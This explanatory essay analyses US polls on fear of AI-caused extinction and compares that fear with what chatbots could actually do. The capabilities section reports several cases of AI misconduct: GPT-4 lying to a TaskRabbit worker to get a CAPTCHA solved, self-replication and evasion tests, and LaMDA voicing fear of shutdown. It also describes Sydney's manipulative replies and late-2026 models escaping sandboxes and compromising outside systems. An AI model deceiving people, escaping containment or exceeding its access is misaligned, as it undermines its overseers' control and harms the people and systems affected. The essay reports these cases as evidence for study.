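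The polls do not show a trend in fear of AI or in support for a pause, because their questions differed. YouGov's 46 per cent in 2023 came from a question about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac's 73 per cent came from one about systems that could potentially threaten survival. On a pause, 69 per cent in YouGov's first poll backed stopping some kinds of AI development for six months, and 48 per cent in Politico's poll backed a pause with no end date.

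Poll questions asked more than once suggest a more modest change that autumn. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do harm in daily life was 53 per cent in September, close to the 55 per cent of March, so the alarming news had barely changed people's general view of AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, but slipped among conservatives from 45 to 44 per cent. Unless concern had fallen sharply among moderates, the national figure was by then above its 2023 level.

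### Who worried more

That political split is new. In 2023 the right was, if anything, slightly more worried. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's voters. The AI Policy Institute found that 78 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats believed in an eventual threat to the human race. In Politico's 2026 poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The questions differ between polls, so the totals can't be compared to measure change in overall worry, but the two sides can be compared within each poll because they answered the same question.

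Other surveys show the same pattern. About three quarters of Democrats told the AP and NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 63 per cent of Democrats called AI bad for society, while 51 per cent of Republicans called it beneficial, according to WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) shows the clearest reversal. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed.

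In YouGov's series, conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, and nearly all the change is among liberals. That doesn't fit well with the idea that President Trump's supporters followed him in dismissing warnings of existential risk. Liberals may be reacting against a president who wants AI built quickly, or against the companies building it, but the polls don't show which.

In YouGov's April 2023 poll of 1,000 citizens, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and older. Much of this gap had little to do with AI. YouGov had first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 62 per cent of the younger group and 29 per cent of the older one were concerned. Nearly a third of under-30s thought it at least somewhat likely that humanity would end within ten years. But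 younger adults were no more worried than older ones about nuclear weapons or world war, so they weren't more anxious about everything.

By April 2026 the age gap had disappeared, with 43 per cent of under-30s and 44 per cent of people 65 and older concerned about AI ending humanity. The groups had only 283 and 209 people, so each figure could be off by seven points or more, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the absence of a 30-point gap. The previous summer, YouGov (2025) had still found a difference on another question, with 21 per cent of under-30s and 11 per cent of the oldest group naming AI among the most likely causes of human extinction.

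In 2023 Gallup found that only 30 per cent of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI did more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. By 2026 it was 47 per cent, eight points above. So in 2023 young Americans were more likely than older ones to fear that AI would end humanity, but less likely to call it harmful. By 2026 they were more likely to call it harmful, but no more afraid of extinction. These are evidently separate opinions, and a poll on one is a poor guide to the other.

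In April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 per cent of those who never used them. The two groups were equally worried about nuclear weapons. Frequent users at that time were early adopters, and many were probably young, so age may explain part of the difference. At the end of 2024, concern was also higher among Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI (49 per cent) than among adults in general (36 per cent).

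Users could be worried about AI and still think well of it. In June 2025, 51 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27 per cent a negative one, while the public as a whole leaned heavily towards negative. In the Rutgers survey of August 2026, 48 per cent of daily users said they were worried about AI.

Working in technology seems to make little difference to how worried people are. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 41 per cent of all adults. Most of those who had worked in the industry are presumably non-specialists too, but they are the people an office would be likely to ask.

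## What do those poll numbers measure?

In April 2023, 46 per cent of American adults said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and an estimated 4 per cent chose AI. The two figures don't conflict, because a person can be somewhat concerned about several dangers but can choose only one as the most likely.

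Most polls on the subject measure prompted concern, the worry people report when a survey names the danger. They reveal little about salience, which is what comes to mind unasked or affects how people vote. Fear of AI scores far higher on prompted concern than on salience, so an accurate headline figure can still make people seem more preoccupied with the danger than they were.

### The same question in a different setting

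Critics of YouGov's first poll reasonably complained that it asked about the end of the human race only after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoting the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". For its second poll, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question to after the one on extinction. It also began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause, over periods from ten years to a million, and how concerned people were about that. It then listed AI as one of nine possible causes. The 10 per cent who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity skipped the question on concern about AI.

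Concern was again 46 per cent, so the earlier questions probably hadn't produced the first result. But the key question still named AI, and "somewhat concerned" was still an easy answer. The changes may also have cancelled each other out, since removing the letter's warning should lower concern, while a list of nine ways for humanity to end might raise it.

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
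|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

The four threats above AI are all familiar from history or the news, and people who later explained why they ranked AI lower often said that other dangers were closer. At the bottom of the table, a quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, which suggests that it doesn't take much fear to give that answer.

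Concern also differs from perceived likelihood. When YouGov asked how likely each cause was, 62 per cent called an act of God at least somewhat likely, placing it third, but it came only sixth on concern. AI came seventh on likelihood, at 44 per cent, and fifth on concern.

The oddest result came from the general question at the start, where only 43 per cent said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. That is lower than the figure for AI alone, although anyone who fears extinction by AI presumably fears extinction. Only 17 per cent were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83 per cent were concerned about at least one. At least 40 per cent of the sample therefore expressed no concern about extinction in general, then expressed concern about a specific cause.

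YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A named cause gives people something to picture. But the fallacy is about probability, not worry. It may be sensible to worry more about missiles, which governments can do something about, than about "the end" in the abstract. Either way, naming AI seems to create some of the concern that the poll measures.

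### Wordings of the pause question

YouGov also tested whether its description of the pause letter had swayed people. It randomly gave each respondent in the second poll one of three versions of the question. One asked only about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Another repeated the original wording, which cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened highly beneficial research.

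| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April: letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April: leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

Wording made little difference in the second poll. But each version went to only about 330 people, so chance could easily produce gaps of up to about seven points or hide a modest effect.

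Support fell from 69 to 61 per cent in about a week between two YouGov polls with identical wording, more than chance would usually produce. By the second poll, the letter was no longer fresh news, the question came later in the survey, and the sample covered only citizens. The polls don't show which of these differences mattered. In the first poll, 41 per cent were strongly in favour and 28 per cent somewhat in favour (YouGov, 2023), so a good deal of the support was mild to begin with.

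The answer options also affect the results. Rethink Priorities let people say they were neutral, and 20 per cent did, which may explain its lower support better than its more balanced wording does. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of some 28 surveys, lists YouGov polls in which support for a six-month pause ranged from 56 to 80 per cent. In the poll with 80 per cent support, nearly everyone else opposed the pause, so respondents probably had no "not sure" option. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version. The polls are good evidence that Americans leaned towards caution, but much weaker evidence of how many felt strongly about it.

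### Asking about worry directly

Someone who says they are "concerned" about extinction from AI might mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Rethink Priorities separated these meanings in its April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults, recruited online through Prolific and weighted to match the population. It asked respondents how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72 per cent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot or more. The question covered every harm from AI, so daily worry about a takeover must have been even rarer.

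The likelihood questions also gave low numbers. Nine per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. When YouGov set no time limit, 44 per cent had called it at least somewhat likely, though some may have been thinking of the distant future.

In the question that produced the 4 per cent figure for AI, 42 per cent chose nuclear war, the most common answer, and 8 per cent chose pandemics. Respondents could give only one answer, so someone who thought AI almost as dangerous as nuclear war was counted the same way as someone who had never thought about AI. Allowing more answers raises the figure. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16 per cent included AI, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 34 per cent for climate change.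 Three per cent chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives some idea of how many answers were jokes.

People might also hide a belief that sounds foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent and the mean 18, above the 9 per cent who said so themselves. A few people may have hidden their views, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were.

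The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University told people that AI meant computers that can think for themselves, and 9 per cent expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase and estimated 48 per cent. The answer options also differed, so the phrase can't explain the whole gap, but opinion is unlikely to have improved that much while the warnings were spreading.

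Rethink Priorities repeated the daily worry question with 2,407 adults on 2–3 June, after most of that spring's warnings. The share who worried a little or not at all fell from 72 per cent in April to 68 per cent. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen American in June had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The warnings had been heavily publicised but had barely affected how much people worried from day to day. In the same poll, however, 59 per cent agreed with the extinction statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

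### Three answers to one question

The June poll also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 per cent, the median about 15 and the most common answer about 1. Ten invented answers show how one group of people can produce all three figures:

1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 62, 80

The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26. The middle two are 10 and 20, so the median is 15, and the most common answer is 1. The two highest answers account for 142 of the 260, and without them the mean would fall to just under 15. If the person who said 80 had said 30, the mean would drop to 21, but the median and the most common answer would stay the same.

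Americans' average estimate of the chance of extinction was one in four, but their most common answer was one in a hundred. Because a journalist could accurately report either figure, Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole spread of answers. It estimated that 13 per cent of adults would put the chance at exactly zero.

Even the median of 15 per cent is doubtful. In April, when people chose from verbal answers and were asked about shorter periods, about two thirds called extinction from AI "not at all likely". AI Impacts mentions another 2023 survey with a median of 1 per cent, and argues that people's true estimates, if they have any, must be well below 15 per cent because they consider several other threats bigger. The arithmetic supports this, since someone who gives AI and four other independent threats a 15 per cent chance each must accept a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁵) that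 at least one of them will end humanity by 2100. Only 51 per cent of people in YouGov's second poll thought the end of humanity at least somewhat likely, even within a thousand years.

Asking for a percentage may push estimates up, because few people think of answering 0.001 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of long odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

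The lightning example may have pulled answers down just as percentages had pulled them up, so the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He was talking about experts and practised forecasters, and the problem must be worse for people who have never had to put a number on extinction.

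### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers a separate sample of 1,101 people, again from Prolific. The 342 who disagreed with the extinction statement explained why in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations by theme. An explanation could fall under several themes.

The most common reason, in 36 per cent of the explanations, was that other problems mattered more. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and many brought up climate change. Respondents below the median age gave this reason more often than older ones (43 against 28 per cent). Another 23 per cent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. One person had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years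 later", and another said Siri couldn't take down a text message properly.

Only 9 per cent said that AI would remain under human control, the most direct objection to the idea of a takeover. Some of them thought a program could do only what its programmers had told it to do, and one asked why nobody could switch the computer off. Bostrom tried to answer that question with his argument about the sand-counting machine. Five per cent thought AI incapable of causing harm, often because it has no consciousness or emotions, and 3 per cent called the idea science fiction.

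These figures come from an unweighted sample, and people often make up reasons for a view after they have formed it. They do show that people could disagree with the statement without feeling safe. A person who ranks AI below nuclear war may still want strict rules for it, and several who ruled out extinction were worried about governments or criminals using AI. "Not yet" is also a weaker objection than it may sound, because it disputes only the urgency of the danger, and the signers were mostly worried about future systems.

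### What people bring up themselves

Open questions don't prompt people to think of AI. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and 9 per cent mentioned AI. The year before, about 17 per cent of Britons picked AI when YouGov gave them a list to choose from. More people mentioned climate change unprompted (58 per cent) than picked it from the list (38 per cent). Perhaps AI doesn't occur to people until they see it on a list, or they think of it but feel silly writing it down.

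The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives US results for a similar question. Seven per cent named AI in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in 2026. Each survey had only 300 participants, all from Prolific, and the observatory calls the method rough, but the doubling since April 2023 is too large to be explained by chance. Over the same three years, YouGov's figure for prompted concern went from 46 to 45 per cent. If both series are right, about as many people as before say they are concerned when a pollster names AI, but more of them now think of it unprompted.

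People who see AI as a possible cause of extinction often do not make it a priority when they vote. In 2023 fewer than 1 per cent of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem, according to AI Impacts. In the June 2026 poll by the online magazine The Argument, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

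By those figures, only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. The other 4 per cent who ranked AI that highly did not think extinction likely, so they were presumably thinking of jobs, children or something else. About 7 per cent of voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these estimates rough, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated it as a political priority.

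### Shallow worry or crowded-out worry

Perhaps the worry is shallow, and people who have never considered the subject give an opinion because a pollster asks for one. Rethink Priorities warned in April 2023 that questions on such an unfamiliar topic might collect "pseudo-opinions". The estimates of extinction risk look very much like pseudo-opinions, since a change of format can shift them by a factor of hundreds of thousands. It is also hard to believe that a quarter of voters firmly expect human extinction yet care more about almost everything else.

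The other possibility is that people do worry about AI but consider other matters more pressing. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in that autumn's congressional elections. Respondents to an AP-NORC poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), also ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. A low rank doesn't prove indifference. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1 per cent of 1,500 likely voters in contested districts wanted Congress to put AI first, but 2 per cent chose the conflict with Iran and 1 per cent chose housing, even though Americans clearly care about the cost of a home.

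Low daily worry is ambiguous for a similar reason. Rethink Priorities had no figures on how much people worried about other issues, so 72 per cent worrying little about AI might be typical of any large and distant danger, such as nuclear war.

Jain and his colleagues at The Argument think a danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Their own poll offers some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This suggests that concern grows as the effects become visible, at least when jobs are at stake. In a sudden takeover, people might not have time to react that way.

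The economy may crowd out AI as an issue less than it seems to. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, with AI as a new tool of an already rigged economy. A voter who names the economy could then be partly thinking of AI. That worry would be about losing work, and 79 per cent of the public in Blue Rose's research feared that the government had no plan for whole industries being displaced. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such everyday worries to raise AI's political salience. If they are right, AI could become a major election issue even if no more people fear a takeover.

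The crowding-out explanation therefore fits worry about AI in general better than fear of a takeover. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, daily worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. The preference for caution also survived changes of wording and opposing arguments, which a pure pseudo-opinion might not have. Fear of extinction looks shallower, because it depends more on the question and seems to have little influence on what people treat as important. It is surely deep for some people, but a poll that counts everyone who is "somewhat concerned" doesn't separate them from the rest. Repeating the poll with a new sample each time also doesn't show whether the people who were concerned in 2026 were the same ones as in 2023.

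## How did the fear compare with what the chatbots could do?

The strongest model the public could use in 2023 was GPT-4, and it could not have carried out a takeover. Before the release, OpenAI had outsiders test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, get money and avoid being shut down, and it did badly at all three. But the people who issued warnings that spring were mostly worried about later systems, some of which now exist.

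### Exams and errors

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results on exams designed for people. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these exams, but a minority of the questions had appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. The table shows where GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, would have ranked among human candidates.

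| Exam | GPT-4 (percentile) | GPT-3.5 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | about 99th | about 63rd |
| Bar exam for American lawyers (simulated) | about 90th | about 10th |
| Law school admission test | about 88th | about 40th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces programming contests | below 5th | below 5th |

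GPT-4's bar exam result spread most widely, and anyone who knew only that result could easily have pictured a machine as able as a good lawyer. The results in the bottom half of the table were weaker. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, less than the 37.5 a candidate gets for leaving every question blank. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles on the practice site Leetcode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Many office workers had tried only the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

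GPT-4 also made things up, though less often than GPT-3.5. Asked in one test for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins. It had little information about events after September 2021, did not learn from experience, and could accept obviously false statements from a user. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, the probabilities it gave to its answers matched how often they were right. They matched considerably less well after that training, which made its confidence a less reliable guide to whether an answer was correct.

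### Could GPT-4 act on its own?

Passing an exam requires no planning or action, so the more relevant test was one by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became the research group METR. OpenAI gave ARC early versions of GPT-4. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a rented cloud computer and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. It also tried the model on smaller tasks involved in doing this, such as tricking a particular person into giving up a password, installing another language model on a new server and hiding its traces. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself.

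One part of the test became famous. ARC had the model use TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

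ARC came up with the idea of hiring someone, which was one of the tasks in the test. The model seems to have come up with the lie itself, because OpenAI's account mentions no instruction to deceive anyone. People who feared AI could fairly cite this as a case of a system deceiving a person to finish a task. But the lie was about a CAPTCHA, and the model could not complete the larger task.

The reassuring result was weaker evidence than it seemed. ARC's experiments were preliminary, and ARC could not train the model further for the task. It also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests of the final version, but released it anyway. Stronger evidence came after the release, when people around the world used GPT-4 for months and no copy of it set itself up independently.

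Most takeover stories depend on an AI breaking into computers, and GPT-4 was also weak at this. Security experts hired by OpenAI found that it could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough, but that it "performed poorly at building exploits", the code that uses a flaw to break in. It was better at writing a convincing phishing email when given background on the target.

### How long a task could it finish?

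Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, offer a way to put GPT-4's limits in human terms. These researchers, most of them at METR, collected 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. They timed skilled people on most of them and estimated the rest. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is a script, and the longest take 30 hours. They ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

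P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. A model therefore has a 50 per cent chance of success when *t* equals *h*, its time horizon.

The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from February 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Across all the models, it doubled about every 207 days. At that rate, starting from GPT-2, it would have reached about five minutes by GPT-4's release in March 2023 (2 × 2^(1489/207) seconds). Horizons for 80 per cent success are four to six times shorter, so GPT-4 was probably reliable only for jobs that take a person about a minute.

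The five-minute figure is rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed this kind of data with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Within that range, a small difference in ability can change a model's horizon a lot, so GPT-4's true horizon could as easily be two minutes or twenty. The tasks were also tidier than most real work, and models did worse on the messier ones. Either way, a takeover would presumably require much more than twenty minutes of skilled work.

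Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up too early. A system that makes these mistakes would struggle to outmanoeuvre people trying to switch it off.

### LaMDA, Sydney and Auto-GPT

Few people outside the field read test results like these. They heard about particular chatbots that seemed to want something.

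The first of these stories came before ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was responsible for checking whether an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA produced hateful language. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that he believed it was sentient, or able to feel. He published an edited transcript in which LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off, which it compared to death. Google put him on leave, said its reviewers had found no evidence for his claim, and dismissed him the following month.

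LaMDA's replies depended heavily on who was asking. Lemoine had raised the subject by saying he assumed that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself a dialogue agent. Lemoine said this was because Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. That describes a text predictor well, but it casts at least as much doubt on his own transcript as on hers.

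Human writing includes many stories about machines that dread being switched off, and a model trained on it can continue one. LaMDA's words were therefore very weak evidence that it felt such dread. They don't settle whether any AI system could have feelings, and the argument that AI could take over doesn't depend on the answer. The episode showed that a fluent chatbot could convince someone who tested chatbots for a living, so it is not surprising that one could unsettle people who had never used a chatbot.

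Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, reached far more people in February 2023. It told one user repeatedly that the year was 2022 and demanded an apology when contradicted. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours on 14 February and asked about its "shadow self", an idea from the psychologist Carl Jung. It wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and later that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and within days it limited them to five exchanges. In March it confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4.

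Sydney's threats were empty because the program could search the web and write text but had no means of blackmailing anyone. Roose had also invited the darker replies, much as Lemoine had. The worrying part was that Microsoft, a large and experienced company, had released a product without knowing that it would behave like this, which is a minor case of developers failing to get the behaviour they intended. Microsoft could fix the problem easily because it owned the servers and could change the rules at any time.

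Auto-GPT, published at the end of March by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, was a response to the objection that chatbots only talk. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 to break it into steps. It carried out a step by searching the web, running code or saving a file, then sent GPT-4 the result and prompted it for the next step. Within weeks it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. People who tried it often found that it repeated the same steps, lost track of the goal and ran up a bill. METR later saw similar problems in GPT-4's failed attempts.

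In April an anonymous user set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It looked up the most powerful weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1961, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. ChaosGPT was not a serious threat, but it showed that someone would be foolish enough to give an AI system a terrible goal, about a week after Auto-GPT's release. The loop around the model had been easy to build. Auto-GPT lacked a more competent model, and several of the richest companies in the world were trying to make one.

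### The sceptics

Some of the best-known sceptics did not base their case on GPT-4's weaknesses. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He had no doubt that machines would one day outsmart people, but he thought it would take many years.

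LeCun said that people who expected AI to take over were projecting human nature onto machines. He also said that any such system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that developers would not build a design they realised was unsafe. He thought people were anxious because they were trying to imagine how to make something safe before anyone had invented it. Nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe, he argued, but turbojets became extremely reliable.

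The criticism that people project human motives onto machines is fair to those who believed what LaMDA or Sydney said, but it does not apply to Bostrom's sand-counting machine, which resists being switched off only because that would stop the counting. The turbojet comparison assumes that engineers can learn from failures, which people who fear a sudden takeover doubt. LeCun and Hinton agreed that machines would overtake people, but disagreed about how soon and about whether developers would see the danger and stop.

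Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who co-founded the computer maker Oxide, raised a more practical objection in a conference talk, *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023). He argues that the stories of extinction all depend on AI engineering something, such as a new bioweapon or microscopic machines, and that engineering takes much more than intelligence. His evidence was his own company's struggle to build a server. The processor kept restarting after 1.25 seconds, although its power supply looked perfect. After weeks, the engineers found that the voltage regulator was setting the right voltage but failing to send the processor a message to confirm it. Another time, a network card worked only if the computer reset it twice, which older computers had been doing for years without Oxide's engineers knowing.

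In Cantrill's experience, the documentation was often wrong and the answer should not have worked, so nobody could have found it by pure thought. His team found it through persistence, curiosity and teamwork. He added, borrowing his daughter's phrase, that AI has no arms or legs. He also wanted to know where people got their figures for the probability of doom.

This is a good argument that a takeover would not be sudden, but a weaker argument that AI could never manage one. If building a server takes months of unexpected failures, a system that wanted a new weapon would also need time for physical experiments, and people might notice them. But persistence and curiosity may not be unique to people, at least in the sense of trying one thing after another until something works. An AI could also use hired people for physical tasks. The TaskRabbit worker was one example. In another of OpenAI's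 tests, an expert connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools, and it used them to find purchasable chemicals similar to a leukaemia drug. The expert then ordered one of the proposed chemicals, and the supplier delivered it to the expert's home. However, if a plan needed thousands of hired workers, any of them could ask what the work was for.

### Two ways to misjudge a chatbot

When people pointed out how poor the chatbots were, the usual reply was that the warnings were about future systems. This is literally true of the pause letter, which applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

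Someone looking at a chatbot in 2023 could make two different mistakes. One was to credit it with intentions because of what it wrote, as Lemoine did. A model's tone is poor evidence of its intentions, because it can write a threat without having any plan to carry it out, and it could also pursue a harmful plan while writing only polite text. The other mistake was to judge future risk by present weakness, like the person who told Rethink Priorities that Siri couldn't take down a text message properly. That is a sound reason not to fear Siri, but it is weak evidence about systems ten or even two years later, because the length of task that models can finish is doubling every seven months.

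A weakness of the reply is that no test of an existing system can refute a worry about a future one. A sceptic could reasonably ask what evidence would reduce the worry. One possible answer, based on Carlsmith's idea of warning shots, is that the fear of takeover would deserve less weight if AI systems became much more capable and went on for years without lying to their developers or breaking out of test environments.

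### What had changed by late 2026

The largest measured change is in cyberattacks, where GPT-4 was weak. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the hardest, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

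GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of 168 dollars, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A member of the public using the ordinary product could not expect the same result against a real company.

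OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra in "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, defines that level as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The jump from no successes to complete success between one model and the next looks sudden, and the institute's chief executive said he had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer. Some of the jump may come from scoring a long task as a pass or a fail. The easier network took 32 steps to compromise. If the steps were independent and allowed no retries, a model that got each one right 90 per cent of the time would finish about 3 per cent of its attempts (0.9³²), and one that got each right 99 per cent of the time would finish about 72 per cent. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore produce an abrupt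 rise in completed attacks, though this explanation doesn't reduce the danger to a company under attack.

Models also escaped the environments that developers meant to keep them in. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that bypassed their isolation controls during a hacking test and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target that company.

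A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI now trains such models with no live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

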